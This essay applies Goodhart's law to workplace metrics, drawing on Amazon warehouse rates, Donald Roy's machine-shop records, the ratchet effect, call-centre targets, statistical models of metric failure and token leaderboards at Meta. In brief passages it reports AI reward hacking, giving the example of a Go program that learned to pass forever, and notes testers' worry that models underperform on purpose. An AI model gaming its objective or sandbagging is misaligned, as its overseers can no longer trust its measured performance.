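# How workers game algorithmic metrics, and what this shows about Goodhart's law

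## What a workplace metric measures and what counts as gaming it

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. It began as an economist's remark about central banking. Workplaces are well suited to testing it because employers and online platforms now use numbers collected by software to manage a lot of work, and workers respond to those numbers as well as to the work itself.

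In Amazon's robotics warehouses, a tall container of shelves comes to a picker's station. She finds the item shown on her screen, scans it, then turns and drops it into a bin. Software divides her scans by her hours to get her rate. Pickers told staff of the United States Senate HELP Committee, which investigated the company's warehouses in 2023 and 2024, that Amazon expected between 350 and 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds at the top of that range.

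Amazon's goal is for the picker to get the right item, undamaged, on its way to the customer in time, and to be fit enough to do it again tomorrow. The proxy, or metric, is the recorded number that stands for the goal, in this case items per hour. The stakes are whatever depends on the proxy, which may be pay, job security, access to work or standing among colleagues. For the picker, the main stake is her job. Each week Amazon compares eligible workers who do the same task in the same building, and the slowest five per cent may face discipline, which leads to dismissal if it is repeated often enough. Amazon told the Committee that this seldom happens. Standing among colleagues is also at stake. One packer received an on-screen message saying that she ranked 8th out of 63.

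Optimisation pressure is how hard a person searches for ways to improve the number. It rises with the stakes. A picker near the bottom five per cent has far more reason to search than one in the middle of the ranking, who according to the Committee gets neither a bonus nor a promotion for going faster. Pressure also rises with ability, because a veteran who knows exactly when the scanner registers an item can do more to improve the number than an equally motivated recruit in her first week.

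The Committee's majority staff relied heavily on interviews with workers. Amazon denies having fixed quotas and, as The Independent reported, called the findings "wrong on the facts". This dispute matters more for the claims about injuries than for the definitions. The hourly rates above come from workers, but the five per cent rule comes from a letter by Amazon's lawyers.

### How employers compute the common metrics

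Pick rate, the simplest metric, is the number of units handled divided by hours on the task. Amazon also tracks takt time, the average number of seconds between scans, which is close to the inverse of pick rate. One worker had to keep his takt time at 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and the timer kept running while he stretched, used the restroom or dealt with a faulty machine.

Amazon measures gaps in work as "time off task." Under the definitions it gave the Committee, a worker accrues "unknown idle time" by being logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or by being logged on but inactive. Once idle time passes an hour in a shift, it counts as time off task. A stricter earlier rule, which Amazon described in 2020, started counting after five minutes between scans. Workers can receive written warnings for these minutes, and repeated warnings can lead to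 dismissal. In December 2023, one worker had 48 minutes of idle time and explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Metrics in other jobs are no harder to calculate. A ride-hailing or delivery platform calculates a worker's acceptance rate by dividing the number of offers the worker accepted by the number the app sent, usually over a recent period. Workers with a low rate can lose bonuses or priority for better jobs. An activity score is typically the share of short intervals in which software recorded an office worker using the keyboard or mouse. Some employers use it to question a worker's hours or withhold pay for them. Call centres calculate average handle time by adding up the time spent on talking, holding and paperwork after each call, then dividing by the number of calls. They use the result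 in appraisals and staffing plans. A customer rating is normally the mean of the stars that recent customers gave, and a driver whose mean falls below the platform's minimum may lose access to the app.

All of these leave something out even when nobody games them, as the restroom case shows. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the assumption behind such numbers synecdoche, which means taking a part to stand for the whole. A scan count may be accurate and still capture little of what picking involves.

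### Five responses to a target

Suppose the picker's expected rate goes up from 350 to 400 items an hour. She might get better at the job by learning to read the next screen while her hand is still on the last item, so that more orders leave the building in good condition. This is the real improvement the employer hoped for.

She might instead divert effort from the unmeasured parts of the job to the measured one. For example, she might stop checking boxes for crushed corners, bending her knees when she lifts, or helping the new starter at the next station. Amazon also counts scanning errors and disciplines workers for them, so she is more likely to neglect tasks that neither metric covers than to scan less accurately.

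Task selection means choosing or refusing work according to its effect on the metric. If she can choose, the picker takes the phone cases and leaves the sacks of dog food to somebody else. She has little choice at a robotics station, where software decides which shelves to send her. Organisations often have more choice. Bevan and Hood mention a target for English general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours. In many areas, the local health bodies responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Nobody falsified waiting times, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off.

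A worker manipulates a metric when she changes the record without changing the work. A warehouse picker, for example, might scan one item twice, lend her login to a faster colleague for an hour, or scan a stray item every few minutes during a rest so that no idle time builds up on her record.

A picker might also hold back, settling at 405 an hour when she could manage 440, because she expects a higher number to become next month's target. This is output restriction, and she is trying to avoid the ratchet effect, in which managers raise a future target because someone beat the present one. A worker told the Committee that when people hit the required rate, managers "push you to beat your best number". Bevan and Hood find the same calculation among Soviet factory directors, who took care to exceed the plan only slightly. Holding back is harder for a picker acting alone, since Amazon compares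 her with her neighbours and there is always a slowest five per cent.

Under this report's working definition, workers game a metric when they choose an action for its effect on the recorded number rather than on the work the number stands for. The term implies no blame. The definition clearly includes manipulation and excludes real improvement. It includes task selection only when the number drives the choice, so a picker who avoids heavy bags of dog food to protect her bad back isn't gaming the metric.

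People disagree about whether effort diversion counts as gaming. Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion" and include letting performance slide wherever no target applies, so by their definition the picker who stops checking for damage is gaming. She could fairly reply that she has followed instructions. Workers told the Committee that managers came round to talk about speed and never about safety, and someone in that position may reasonably conclude that speed is the job. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which Bevan and Hood cite, ordinary incentives produce the same distortion without any subversion. Targets that omit important parts of the work distort it whether the employer relies on a few good indicators or on many poor ones. The sensible test is the worker's reasons. She is gaming the metric if she knows the check matters and drops it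 to raise her count, but if she took the count as her employer's honest statement of priorities, the employer is at fault for stating them badly.

Output restriction poses a different difficulty because it lowers the worker's measured rate. It still fits the definition when a picker slows down to keep her next target from rising. A picker who slows down because her shoulders can't sustain 440 an hour for ten hours is not gaming the metric, but both kinds of slowdown look identical in the log.

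### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each tended to target whichever measure of money had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and by 1975 many of those relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that the breakdowns were worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he proposed, as "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a blog's repost of his own account, he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Chance probably explains some of the collapse, because the relation that has looked steadiest so far was probably steady partly by luck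 and is likely to be less steady later.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how governments evaluate their programmes, had a similar idea at about the same time as Goodhart or a little earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates the ways a metric can fail into four types, notes that Campbell arguably came first. Campbell's law is that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

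His police example shows both. Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted the number. They could also raise it through plea bargains, which corrupted the justice process. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

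The sentence most people now quote came later, from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had reworded a line from Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". She gave the example of exam marks, where an upper second becomes less useful for telling students apart the more a university expects them to get one.

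People use the three statements interchangeably, but they are different claims. Goodhart's is that a statistical relation collapses. Campbell's is that people corrupt a number and the activity itself gets worse. Strathern's is that a measure stops being useful for judging. In the warehouse, one claim can hold when another fails. If every picker drops the damage check to the same degree, the ranking of pickers by speed is as informative as before, so Strathern's claim fails, but more customers get crushed boxes, so Campbell's holds. If every picker settles just above the target, a manager can no longer tell the quick from the slow, so Strathern's claim holds even though each parcel gets the same care as before. A study that finds one kind of damage therefore doesn't establish the others. All three claims involve degradation, a weakening of the link between metric and goal after stakes are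 attached to the metric.

The same vocabulary has spread to artificial intelligence, where specification gaming, or reward hacking, means behaviour by an AI system that scores well on its stated objective but fails its intended purpose. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe a re-creation of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, which learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing. They add that training such a model means adjusting it to improve a numerical score, so the measure is the target from the start. Whether an AI system is gaming its objective depends only on the results, whereas whether a worker is gaming a metric depends on her reasons.

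### Why a rule change is better evidence than a story

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. A picker's account of scanning an item twice shows that this happens, but not how many others do it or whether the target is the cause, since people also cut corners in jobs where nobody measures their work.

Official figures alone are not much help in detecting gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that when the figures show a target was met, managers who do not know what kind of people they are dealing with cannot tell whether all is well, whether staff neglected unmeasured work to meet the target, whether they met it in a way that defeated its purpose, or whether someone falsified the data.

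Bevan and Hood studied a natural experiment in the United Kingdom, meaning a change that researchers did not design but that exposes comparable groups to different conditions. From 2001, the Department of Health published star ratings for health care organisations in England, which combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score. Managers with poor results were at greater risk of being fired. The other UK countries also assessed performance, but without public shaming, direct rewards or direct sanctions. If waiting times fall only in England, the higher stakes are a better explanation than a general advance in medicine.

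The fall could still come from how the figures were recorded, so a second measure that managers do not control is useful. Thomas and Uminsky cite the same study's finding that officially 90 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they were. Patients judge time poorly, but they would have to overestimate their waits far more often than they underestimate them to produce a gap of 21 points.

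A change in a work rule can allow the same kind of comparison for a workforce that the border allowed for hospitals. The picker has the same station and shelves before and after the change, but the stakes attached to her count are different. If double scans appear in the log when discipline starts and disappear when it stops, her character cannot explain them, because it did not change. This evidence also does not depend on her confessing.

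All of this assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is often false. Amazon paused discipline for slow work in March 2020, but the pause is an imperfect test for the picker because it came with the pandemic, which changed what people ordered and who turned up to work. An internal Amazon team also found that, while speed write-ups were suspended, warehouse managers wrote up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety, so the threat of discipline had partly shifted to those areas.

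## Holding back output and playing the quota before algorithms

Unlike most ways of gaming a metric, restricting output makes the number look worse, at least for now. Workers do it because they are thinking about what their employer will do with the number later. Factory workers held back output long before employers gave them scanners, and a few sociologists took jobs beside them and recorded how much they held back.

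### The ratchet effect over two weeks

Suppose a packer has a quota of 100 crates a week and earns a bonus of $1 for every crate above it. She can manage 120, but she would want 40 cents for the extra effort of each crate beyond 100. She loses her job if she misses a quota, so she always meets it. Her employer sets the second week's quota at whatever she packed in the first, and the job ends after the second week.

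| | Works flat out in both weeks | Holds back in week one |
|---|---|---|
| Week one output | 120 | 100 |
| Week one bonus | $20 | $0 |
| Week two quota | 120 | 100 |
| Week two output | 120 | 120 |
| Week two bonus | $0 | $20 |
| Cost of extra effort, both weeks | $16 | $8 |
| Bonus minus effort | $4 | $12 |

Holding back leaves her $8 better off. Her employer pays the same $20 in bonuses but gets 220 crates instead of 240. Each extra crate in week one earns her a dollar, then costs her a dollar in week two by raising her quota. Over the two weeks, the extra work tires her and earns her no extra bonus.

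An employer might instead add only half of any excess to the next quota. An extra crate then brings her a dollar now, costs 40 cents in effort and loses her 50 cents later, so she gains 10 cents and produces as much as she can. But if the higher quota stays in force for two later weeks, she loses a full dollar later, and she again does better by holding back. In general, with a bonus b per crate, an effort cost c, and a share k of the excess added to the quota for n later weeks, an extra crate now is worth b − c − nkb. She holds back when this is negative, which is more likely the longer she expects to stay in the job.

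Economists first studied this problem with factories in mind. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled an enterprise that weighs the immediate reward for a good result against the higher target that would follow. According to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, the idea was prominent in studies by Berliner (1954) and Bergson (1976) of Soviet planning, under which a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target in later years.

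Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start with a planner who needs a factory's output figures because he doesn't know what it can produce. A manager who produces more gives the planner information that he can use against the manager. The planner could promise to leave the target alone, but such promises are hard to make binding. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that contracts cost money to write and that nobody can foresee every contingency, so organisations leave people discretion. People with that discretion can use what the other side has revealed.

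Workers who can take their skills elsewhere have some protection from the ratchet effect. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects without labour market competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

### Donald Roy's ten months of pay records

American researchers had found output restriction in factories well before this theory. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, studied it among workers without a union, so union rules cannot be the whole explanation. In the early 1930s, researchers watched fourteen men assemble telephone equipment in the Bank Wiring Room at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago. The men kept their output to an informal ceiling even though the pay scheme rewarded higher output.

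The most useful numbers come from Roy (2000), *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*, the French translation of an article he published in 1952. Donald Roy, a student at the University of Chicago, worked as a drill operator in a steel plant's machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945. For ten of those months he wrote up each day's work and conversations, mostly from memory. He did not tell the managers or his workmates that he was studying them.

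The plant paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Operators called earning more than the minimum "making out", and Roy did so in almost exactly half of his 1,351 hours of piecework.

His hourly earnings fell into two clusters, whereas they should have spread around one middle value if he had tried equally hard on every job. In 74 per cent of the hours when he made out, he earned between $1.25 and $1.34, and he exceeded that range for only an hour and a half in ten months. When he failed to make out, his output was most often worth between 35 and 54 cents an hour. Both clusters appear in his first four months and in the next six, so they don't come from a beginner slowly learning the job.

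The upper heap came from what Roy called quota restriction. The quota was a ceiling the men set themselves rather than a minimum set by management. Before he had a machine of his own, Roy told Jack Starkey, an expert driller, that he hoped to average $1.25 an hour. Starkey angrily replied that this was the most anyone could turn in, even if he could do more. He said management would pay a higher figure "once", and then the Methods Department would retime the job and halve the price. Roy learned from further reprimands that the highest safe figure was $1.29. Starkey also told him about two men on different shifts who had raced each other up to $1.65 on the same machine. Management halved the price, and they were stuck with the job because nobody else would take it.

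On well-paid work, which the men called "gravy jobs", operators reached the ceiling early and then idled, or put finished pieces aside in a "kitty" to turn in another day. Between March and August, Roy idled for an average of 1.39 hours per eight-hour day on quota jobs. His idle time rose from under an hour in March to just over two hours in August, because he got faster while the ceiling stayed the same.

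He also estimated what he could have earned without the ceiling. Using his best tested speed on each of 20 jobs, he calculated that he would have averaged $2.01 an hour instead of $1.25, and that the quota wasted 36 per cent of his time on those jobs. He probably could not have kept up that pace at the time, so these estimates are likely too high. On one job, the "NT" brackets, he reached $2.55 in a one-hour test but averaged $2.04 over a full day. At his full-day speed, the quota wasted about three hours of an eight-hour shift on that job, compared with about four at his test speed. Roy thought his estimates were too low, since practice and help from better operators would have made him faster. The idle hours he logged are stronger evidence than these estimates.

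### Goldbricking and the fight over the hinge bases

Roy used "goldbricking", army slang for shirking, to describe the behaviour behind the lower heap. Operators made little effort on badly paid jobs because extra pieces added nothing to their pay until their piecework earnings passed 85 cents an hour. Few thought it worth straining to earn slightly more than this floor. They wanted at least 15 cents more, so they usually made a serious attempt at a job only if it promised $1.00 an hour, not 95 cents.

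Small differences between jobs therefore became large differences in output. In Roy's illustration, an operator who sees that he can make $1.00 an hour on a job works up to $1.25. On a slightly harder job that would pay 95 cents, he gives up, produces 50 cents' worth an hour and collects the guaranteed minimum. The jobs differ by only five cents an hour, but the recorded output differs by 75 cents, so a manager reading the figures would conclude that the second job was far harder than it was.

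Sometimes the men went slower still to bargain for a higher price. For at least nine months the operators on Starkey's machine made hinge bases at two or three an hour. The price was 23 cents each and they were asking for 38. One evening in August a foreman sat behind Al McCann for at least an hour, presumably to find out how fast he could go. McCann worked without a break but deliberately slowly. Two days later he told Roy that the price had gone up to 28 cents and then to 31.

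McCann was holding out for 35 cents, and said that a hinge base took him exactly 16 minutes. A few weeks later he got bored, gave up hope of another rise and sped up his machine. He had restricted his output for so long that he no longer knew how fast he could work. He was soon finishing a day's quota in about six hours, at more than five pieces an hour, and was sorry he had not started sooner.

The men also held back before a job had a price. While the time-study department was preparing to set a rate for some gears, McCann and another operator told Roy to slow down, and he made 64 in a day. The next day, with the price fixed at $7.95 per hundred, he made 150 in seven and a half hours. This is the ratchet effect at its earliest point, when the first measurement sets the first target. People who test AI systems similarly worry that models may underperform on purpose.

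### Calculation or custom

Elton Mayo, the best-known interpreter of the Hawthorne research, thought workers held back output because they did not understand what management was doing. In Roy's summary of his account, managers kept changing their methods to suit new technology, and workers could not follow the economic reasoning. They became frustrated and fell back on a "regressive" social code that set them against management, and holding back output was a symptom of this.

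Roy and his workmates rushed towards the quota when good money was within reach and almost stopped when it wasn't. A habit of slow work should have appeared on every job, so it explains his pay records poorly. One evening McCann was working hard on a new job and asked Roy how many pieces an hour would bring him $1.20. When Roy said 18 or 19, McCann slowed down at once. The operators who reached the quota most often still goldbricked on bad jobs like everyone else, so the shop didn't divide into keen men and lazy ones.

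The records show that the men calculated, but not that they calculated correctly. Roy wrote that talk of price cuts went along with restriction, but that this did not prove the talk caused the restriction. To find out, somebody would have to change conditions so that the fear of cuts faded, and then see whether output rose.

The fear of rate cuts was at least reasonable. Western Electric had a reputation for never cutting a piece rate, which made the men in the Bank Wiring Room look irrational. But Roy quotes John Mills, a telephone engineer, who explained that when a job turned out to pay too much, engineers redesigned it and the company set new terms for it as a new job. Roy's workmates expected the same treatment, with a changed fixture or a different drill size as the excuse.

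Money doesn't explain everything either. In *Back to the Shop Floor*, Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues (2019) compare Roy's work with later factory studies and agree with him that restriction was mostly a sensible response to limited information. They also note that in a later article Roy described men who slowed down when it was safe to earn more, or who worked fast for no financial reason. For these men, making out had become a game, and the money was a way of keeping score. Michael Burawoy, who worked in the same machine shop about thirty years after Roy, found that operators still played this game and judged one another by how well they did. He argued that by playing they came to accept the rules of the factory. This helps explain why men kept chasing a quota in a system they complained about.

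Custom and self-interest are less opposed than the argument with Mayo suggests. An operator who turns in $1.50 an hour keeps the extra money until the piece price falls, and then everyone who does that job earns less. Each operator has a reason to break the ceiling while the others keep to it, so the ceiling holds only if the group enforces it. In Britain, the sociologist Tom Lupton saw workers put pressure on anyone they thought a "job-spoiler", someone who worked fast enough to endanger the rate. At the Wisconsin Motor Corporation, the union openly set a ceiling in 1938 on the output for which members would take immediate piecework pay, as Justice White described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scofield v. NLRB*. The ceiling began as a gentlemen's agreement, and from 1944 the union could enforce it with fines and expulsion. Members could produce more, but the company held back the extra wages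 and paid them out for days when, for example, a machine broke down.

These customs also vary with circumstances, as one would expect if they serve a purpose. Pendleton and colleagues report that Lupton found workers manipulating the bonus system in only one of his two factories, and that he attributed the difference to how stable each firm's market was. Roy's setting may have made restricting output unusually attractive. His translators point out that wartime rules made it hard for workers to leave their jobs, which is close to the condition in which Charness and colleagues found strong ratchet effects. Those rules can't be the only cause, because Burawoy found the same game in the 1970s, long after they had ended.

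### Choosing cases and shortening calls

Office workers can't stockpile parts, but many can influence which cases they take and how long they spend on each. Peter Blau, in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), described an American public employment agency whose goal was to find people work, but which at first judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. A long search for someone hard to place didn't raise an interviewer's count, so interviewers hurried those clients through and focused on people they could place quickly. The agency later counted referrals and placements too, which brought the proxy closer to the goal but also gave interviewers a reason to hide job openings from colleagues and save them for their own clients.

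Average handle time creates a similar temptation in call centres. Suppose the target is six minutes. An agent has taken nine calls of five minutes each when a customer rings with a problem that needs 25 minutes. If she solves it, her average over the ten calls is seven minutes and she misses the target. If she transfers him after three minutes, her average is 4.8, and if she cuts him off after one minute, it is 4.6.

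The customer still has his problem. If a colleague then spends the full 25 minutes on it, the transfer has raised the total staff time from 25 minutes to 28. Yet the call centre's average handle time falls from 25 minutes to 14, because it now counts two calls instead of one. A manager who looks only at that average will see a gain. The manager would have to count how often customers ring back, or follow each problem until somebody solves it, to notice the loss.

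An agent can also avoid long calls by learning to recognise them, for instance by transferring anyone who opens with a billing dispute. Some transfers are proper, and the arithmetic shows only that agents have an incentive to avoid long calls, not how many act on it. The ratchet also gives an agent who could comfortably average four minutes a reason to stay near six if she expects her manager to make four the new target.

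### When the employer can see every minute

Roy's workmates relied on a delay between making a piece and reporting it. They could finish early, keep the surplus in a kitty and turn it in when it suited them. A scanner that logs each item as the worker handles it removes the delay, so workers can't keep a kitty, and the four hours that Roy once spent sitting around the shop would be recorded as idle time.

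The plant's two shifts suggest how workers adapt to being watched. Ed Sokolsky, who ran Starkey's machine at night, said he could do ten hours' worth of work in four and have the rest of the shift to himself. Starkey worked days, when senior managers were around, and had to spread the same sort of work over eight hours. Closer observation took away his rest but did not increase his output. It may also have made the work harder, since Roy found that standing at a machine running below its proper speed made his legs ache. Software that records every pause can push workers towards Starkey's method, and a steady, slightly slow pace is hard to tell from an honest one, a difficulty shared by the foreman who sat behind McCann.

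Tracking makes a bigger difference when the employer uses it to compare workers. Amazon's weekly comparison resets the standard without a Methods Department. If everyone in a group speeds up by ten per cent, the cutoff for the slowest five per cent rises by ten per cent too. Holding back output would help a picker only if all her colleagues did the same, and she would have to persuade a whole building, whereas Starkey needed the agreement of the few men who shared his machine.

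Personal targets give workers the same reason to hold back output that Starkey had. One worker told the Senate committee that managers press pickers to beat their own best numbers. If they do, a picker has reason to keep her best number from getting too high.

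## Four types of Goodhart failure, applied to worker cases

The drill operator who stopped at $1.29 an hour and the call-centre agent who passes on a long call both influence their metrics deliberately. A metric can also mislead an employer when no worker has tried to influence it, and punishing workers doesn't help in that case. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by cause. In their basic model, a regulator (here, the employer) cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, so it acts on M, for example by keeping only the workers who score above a cutoff. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for M in this way makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

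A Goodhart failure is regressional when selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's error. It is extremal when selection moves into a range of values where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. It is causal when the regulator's own action breaks that relationship, and adversarial when another agent with different goals breaks it.

### The picker who had a lucky week

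Suppose a picker's weekly score M is her lasting skill G plus noise, which covers everything else about the week, such as faulty scanners and awkward shelves. Skill and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Her expected skill, measured from the average, is then

Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(noise)) × her score above average.

If skill and noise have equal variances, a picker's expected skill is half as far above average as her score. A picker who scores 2.8 points above average has an expected skill only 1.4 points above average, even though nobody has gamed the metric. If skill and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, her score puts her in about the top 2 per cent of the building, among the workers who are praised when managers rank by score.

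Her expected score next week is also 1.4 above average, so a manager who sees the drop may conclude that success made her lazy. A picker who scores 2.8 points below average will, on average, recover half the gap without any help, and a manager who disciplined her in between will credit the discipline. Amazon partly allows for this by dismissing pickers only if they repeatedly land in the slowest five per cent. Averaging scores over a longer period also helps. Over four weeks of independent noise, the variance of the noise falls to a quarter and the fraction rises to 0.8, so a picker who averages 2.8 above the mean has an expected skill 2.24 above the mean.

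Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental type, because no inexact metric can avoid it. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it isn't Goodhart's law. Choosing basketball players by height alone will miss the best player, who may be only 6'3", but taller players are still better on average. Selecting on height doesn't make it a worse measure than it already was. This objection works for the picker, since a manager who knows that half of a score is noise can halve every score and keep the same ranking. It fails if the share that reflects real performance shrinks as scores get more extreme, which depends on how the errors are distributed.

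### When selecting harder stops helping

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, M = G + error, to work out what happens to G as the regulator keeps a shrinking share of top scorers. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

For example, if one picker is a point more skilled than another, she needs one point less luck to reach any given score. The table shows how many times more likely she is than the other picker to reach that score, depending on how luck (the error in the score) is distributed. The normal errors have a standard deviation of one, the exponential errors have a mean of one, and the chance of a power-law error larger than x is 1/x³.

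| Score to reach, in points above the weaker picker's skill | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence of skill. With exponential errors, a score of 10 is no better evidence than a score of 2. With power-law errors, an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, so at a high enough cutoff the two pickers are almost equally likely to pass, and the employer does little better than choosing at random.

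El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove matching results for whole populations. When the goal and the error are normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between M and G among those selected falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal is uniformly distributed between a minimum and a maximum and the errors are exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because stricter selection stops raising the expected goal but doesn't lower it.

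If the goal is still bounded but the errors follow a power law, the goal's expected value rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply to the average for an unselected group. This is a strong Goodhart's law, because selecting harder eventually lowers the goal. An employer who is too choosy loses all the gains from moderate selection, but does no worse than one who hires at random. The result reverses if the goal has a thicker power-law tail than the error, as it might if a few workers were hundreds of times more productive than the rest. M then becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scorers.

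For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough warning that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the overall correlation between M and G. This threshold is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. It is too cautious for some cases. In one of their own examples, where the goal also had a power-law tail, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

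These results, like the lucky-week arithmetic, assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Gaming usually breaks that assumption. Skipping the damage check, for example, raises a picker's scan count and lowers the quality of her work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore lets the error and the goal depend on each other. It also changes the definitions, judging each case mainly by the expected goal. In the benign form, the correlation vanishes but the expected goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the expected goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. A fall back to the unselected average, which counted as strong under the 2024 definitions, is only weak under these.

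When goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal is approximately (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) times M, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a = b and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which ensures that the expected goal rises with M. Without that assumption, the expected goal can fall as M rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the pickers with the most inflated scores tend to be the worst at the job. The fraction is then −0.25, so a picker who scores four points above average has an expected goal one point below average.

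They also construct a strong case, in which the errors have a thick tail and the largest errors occur where the goal is smallest. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls to zero, its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because a very large error is then so unlikely that it occurs only when the goal is very close to zero.

Neither paper measured errors in a workplace, so it is unclear how often each case occurs at work. A weekly pick rate combines thousands of picks and is limited by how fast a person can move, so its errors probably have thin tails. A count that one person can multiply by leaving software running overnight has no such limit.

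### Fast pickers, busy keyboards and refused orders

Suppose that between 250 and 350 items an hour, the faster pickers are those who waste fewer movements, so speed is a sign of skill. Management then sets the rate at 450, which pickers can reach only by skipping the damage check. This is an extremal failure, because the link between speed and skill was observed in a range that the pickers have left. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version a change in regime, in which the goal G follows one formula up to a threshold value of the metric M and another beyond it. In their other version, model insufficiency, the relationship was always more complex than the metric implied. For example, a manager might fit a straight line to the rates between 250 and 350 and miss a slight curve that causes a large error at 450.

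Raising the rate is also a causal failure. If the employer had only kept its fastest pickers, it would have been selecting among speeds that people reached on their own. Ordering everyone to go faster is an intervention, and it doesn't make pickers more skilled, even though skill produced speed in the old data. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator can break such a link by acting on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, on a step between them, or on the metric directly. A teacher who trains pupils in exam technique, for example, acts on a shared cause of their marks in two different tests. Both marks may rise, but each then predicts the other less well.

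Simulated keyboard activity is an adversarial failure. The employee runs a program that presses keys, so her activity score no longer depends on whether she is working. The employer could ignore this cause of a high score when it chose the metric, because only people pressed the keys then. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect because an employee whose aims differ from the employer's is responding to an incentive. The name comes from a story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the employer had altered the scores itself, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it metric manipulation, which is a causal failure.

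Refused orders are harder to classify, because the type depends on why the courier refused. Say an app offers her 80 nearby deliveries, of which she would complete 95 per cent on time, and 20 distant ones, of which she would complete 60 per cent on time. If she accepts everything, her on-time rate is 88 per cent. If she refuses the distant orders to protect that rate, it rises to 95 per cent, although she rides no faster. This is the kind of adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call non-causal, because she changes which deliveries enter the average without changing what makes a delivery late.

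Another courier may refuse the same 20 orders because they pay too little for the distance. She isn't gaming the metric, but her on-time rate overstates how well she rides by just as much. For the platform, this is closer to a regressional failure, because the rate also depends on something unrelated to her riding. Both couriers leave identical records, and the platform can fix most of the problem without knowing either one's motive by comparing on-time rates only for deliveries of similar length.

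### The token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In spring 2026, employees at two large technology companies could see themselves ranked by how many tokens they used (the units of text that an AI model processes, each about four characters long). One employee built Meta's ranking, "Claudeonomics". According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it tracked more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

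Employees' standing among colleagues was visibly at stake, and their pay may have been too. Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and the company had introduced bonuses of 200 per cent or more for its best performers. *Tokenmaxxing*, a March column in the Deccan Herald, reported that Meta managers had begun to reward heavy users of AI in performance reviews and reprimand light ones. Some employees left AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, running for hours to raise their counts.

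Claudeonomics went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, wrote about it. The notice on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and did not mention gaming. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it without being asked. The closure is therefore not evidence that Meta thought the metric had failed, although the company later told engineers it would not judge their impact by token counts.

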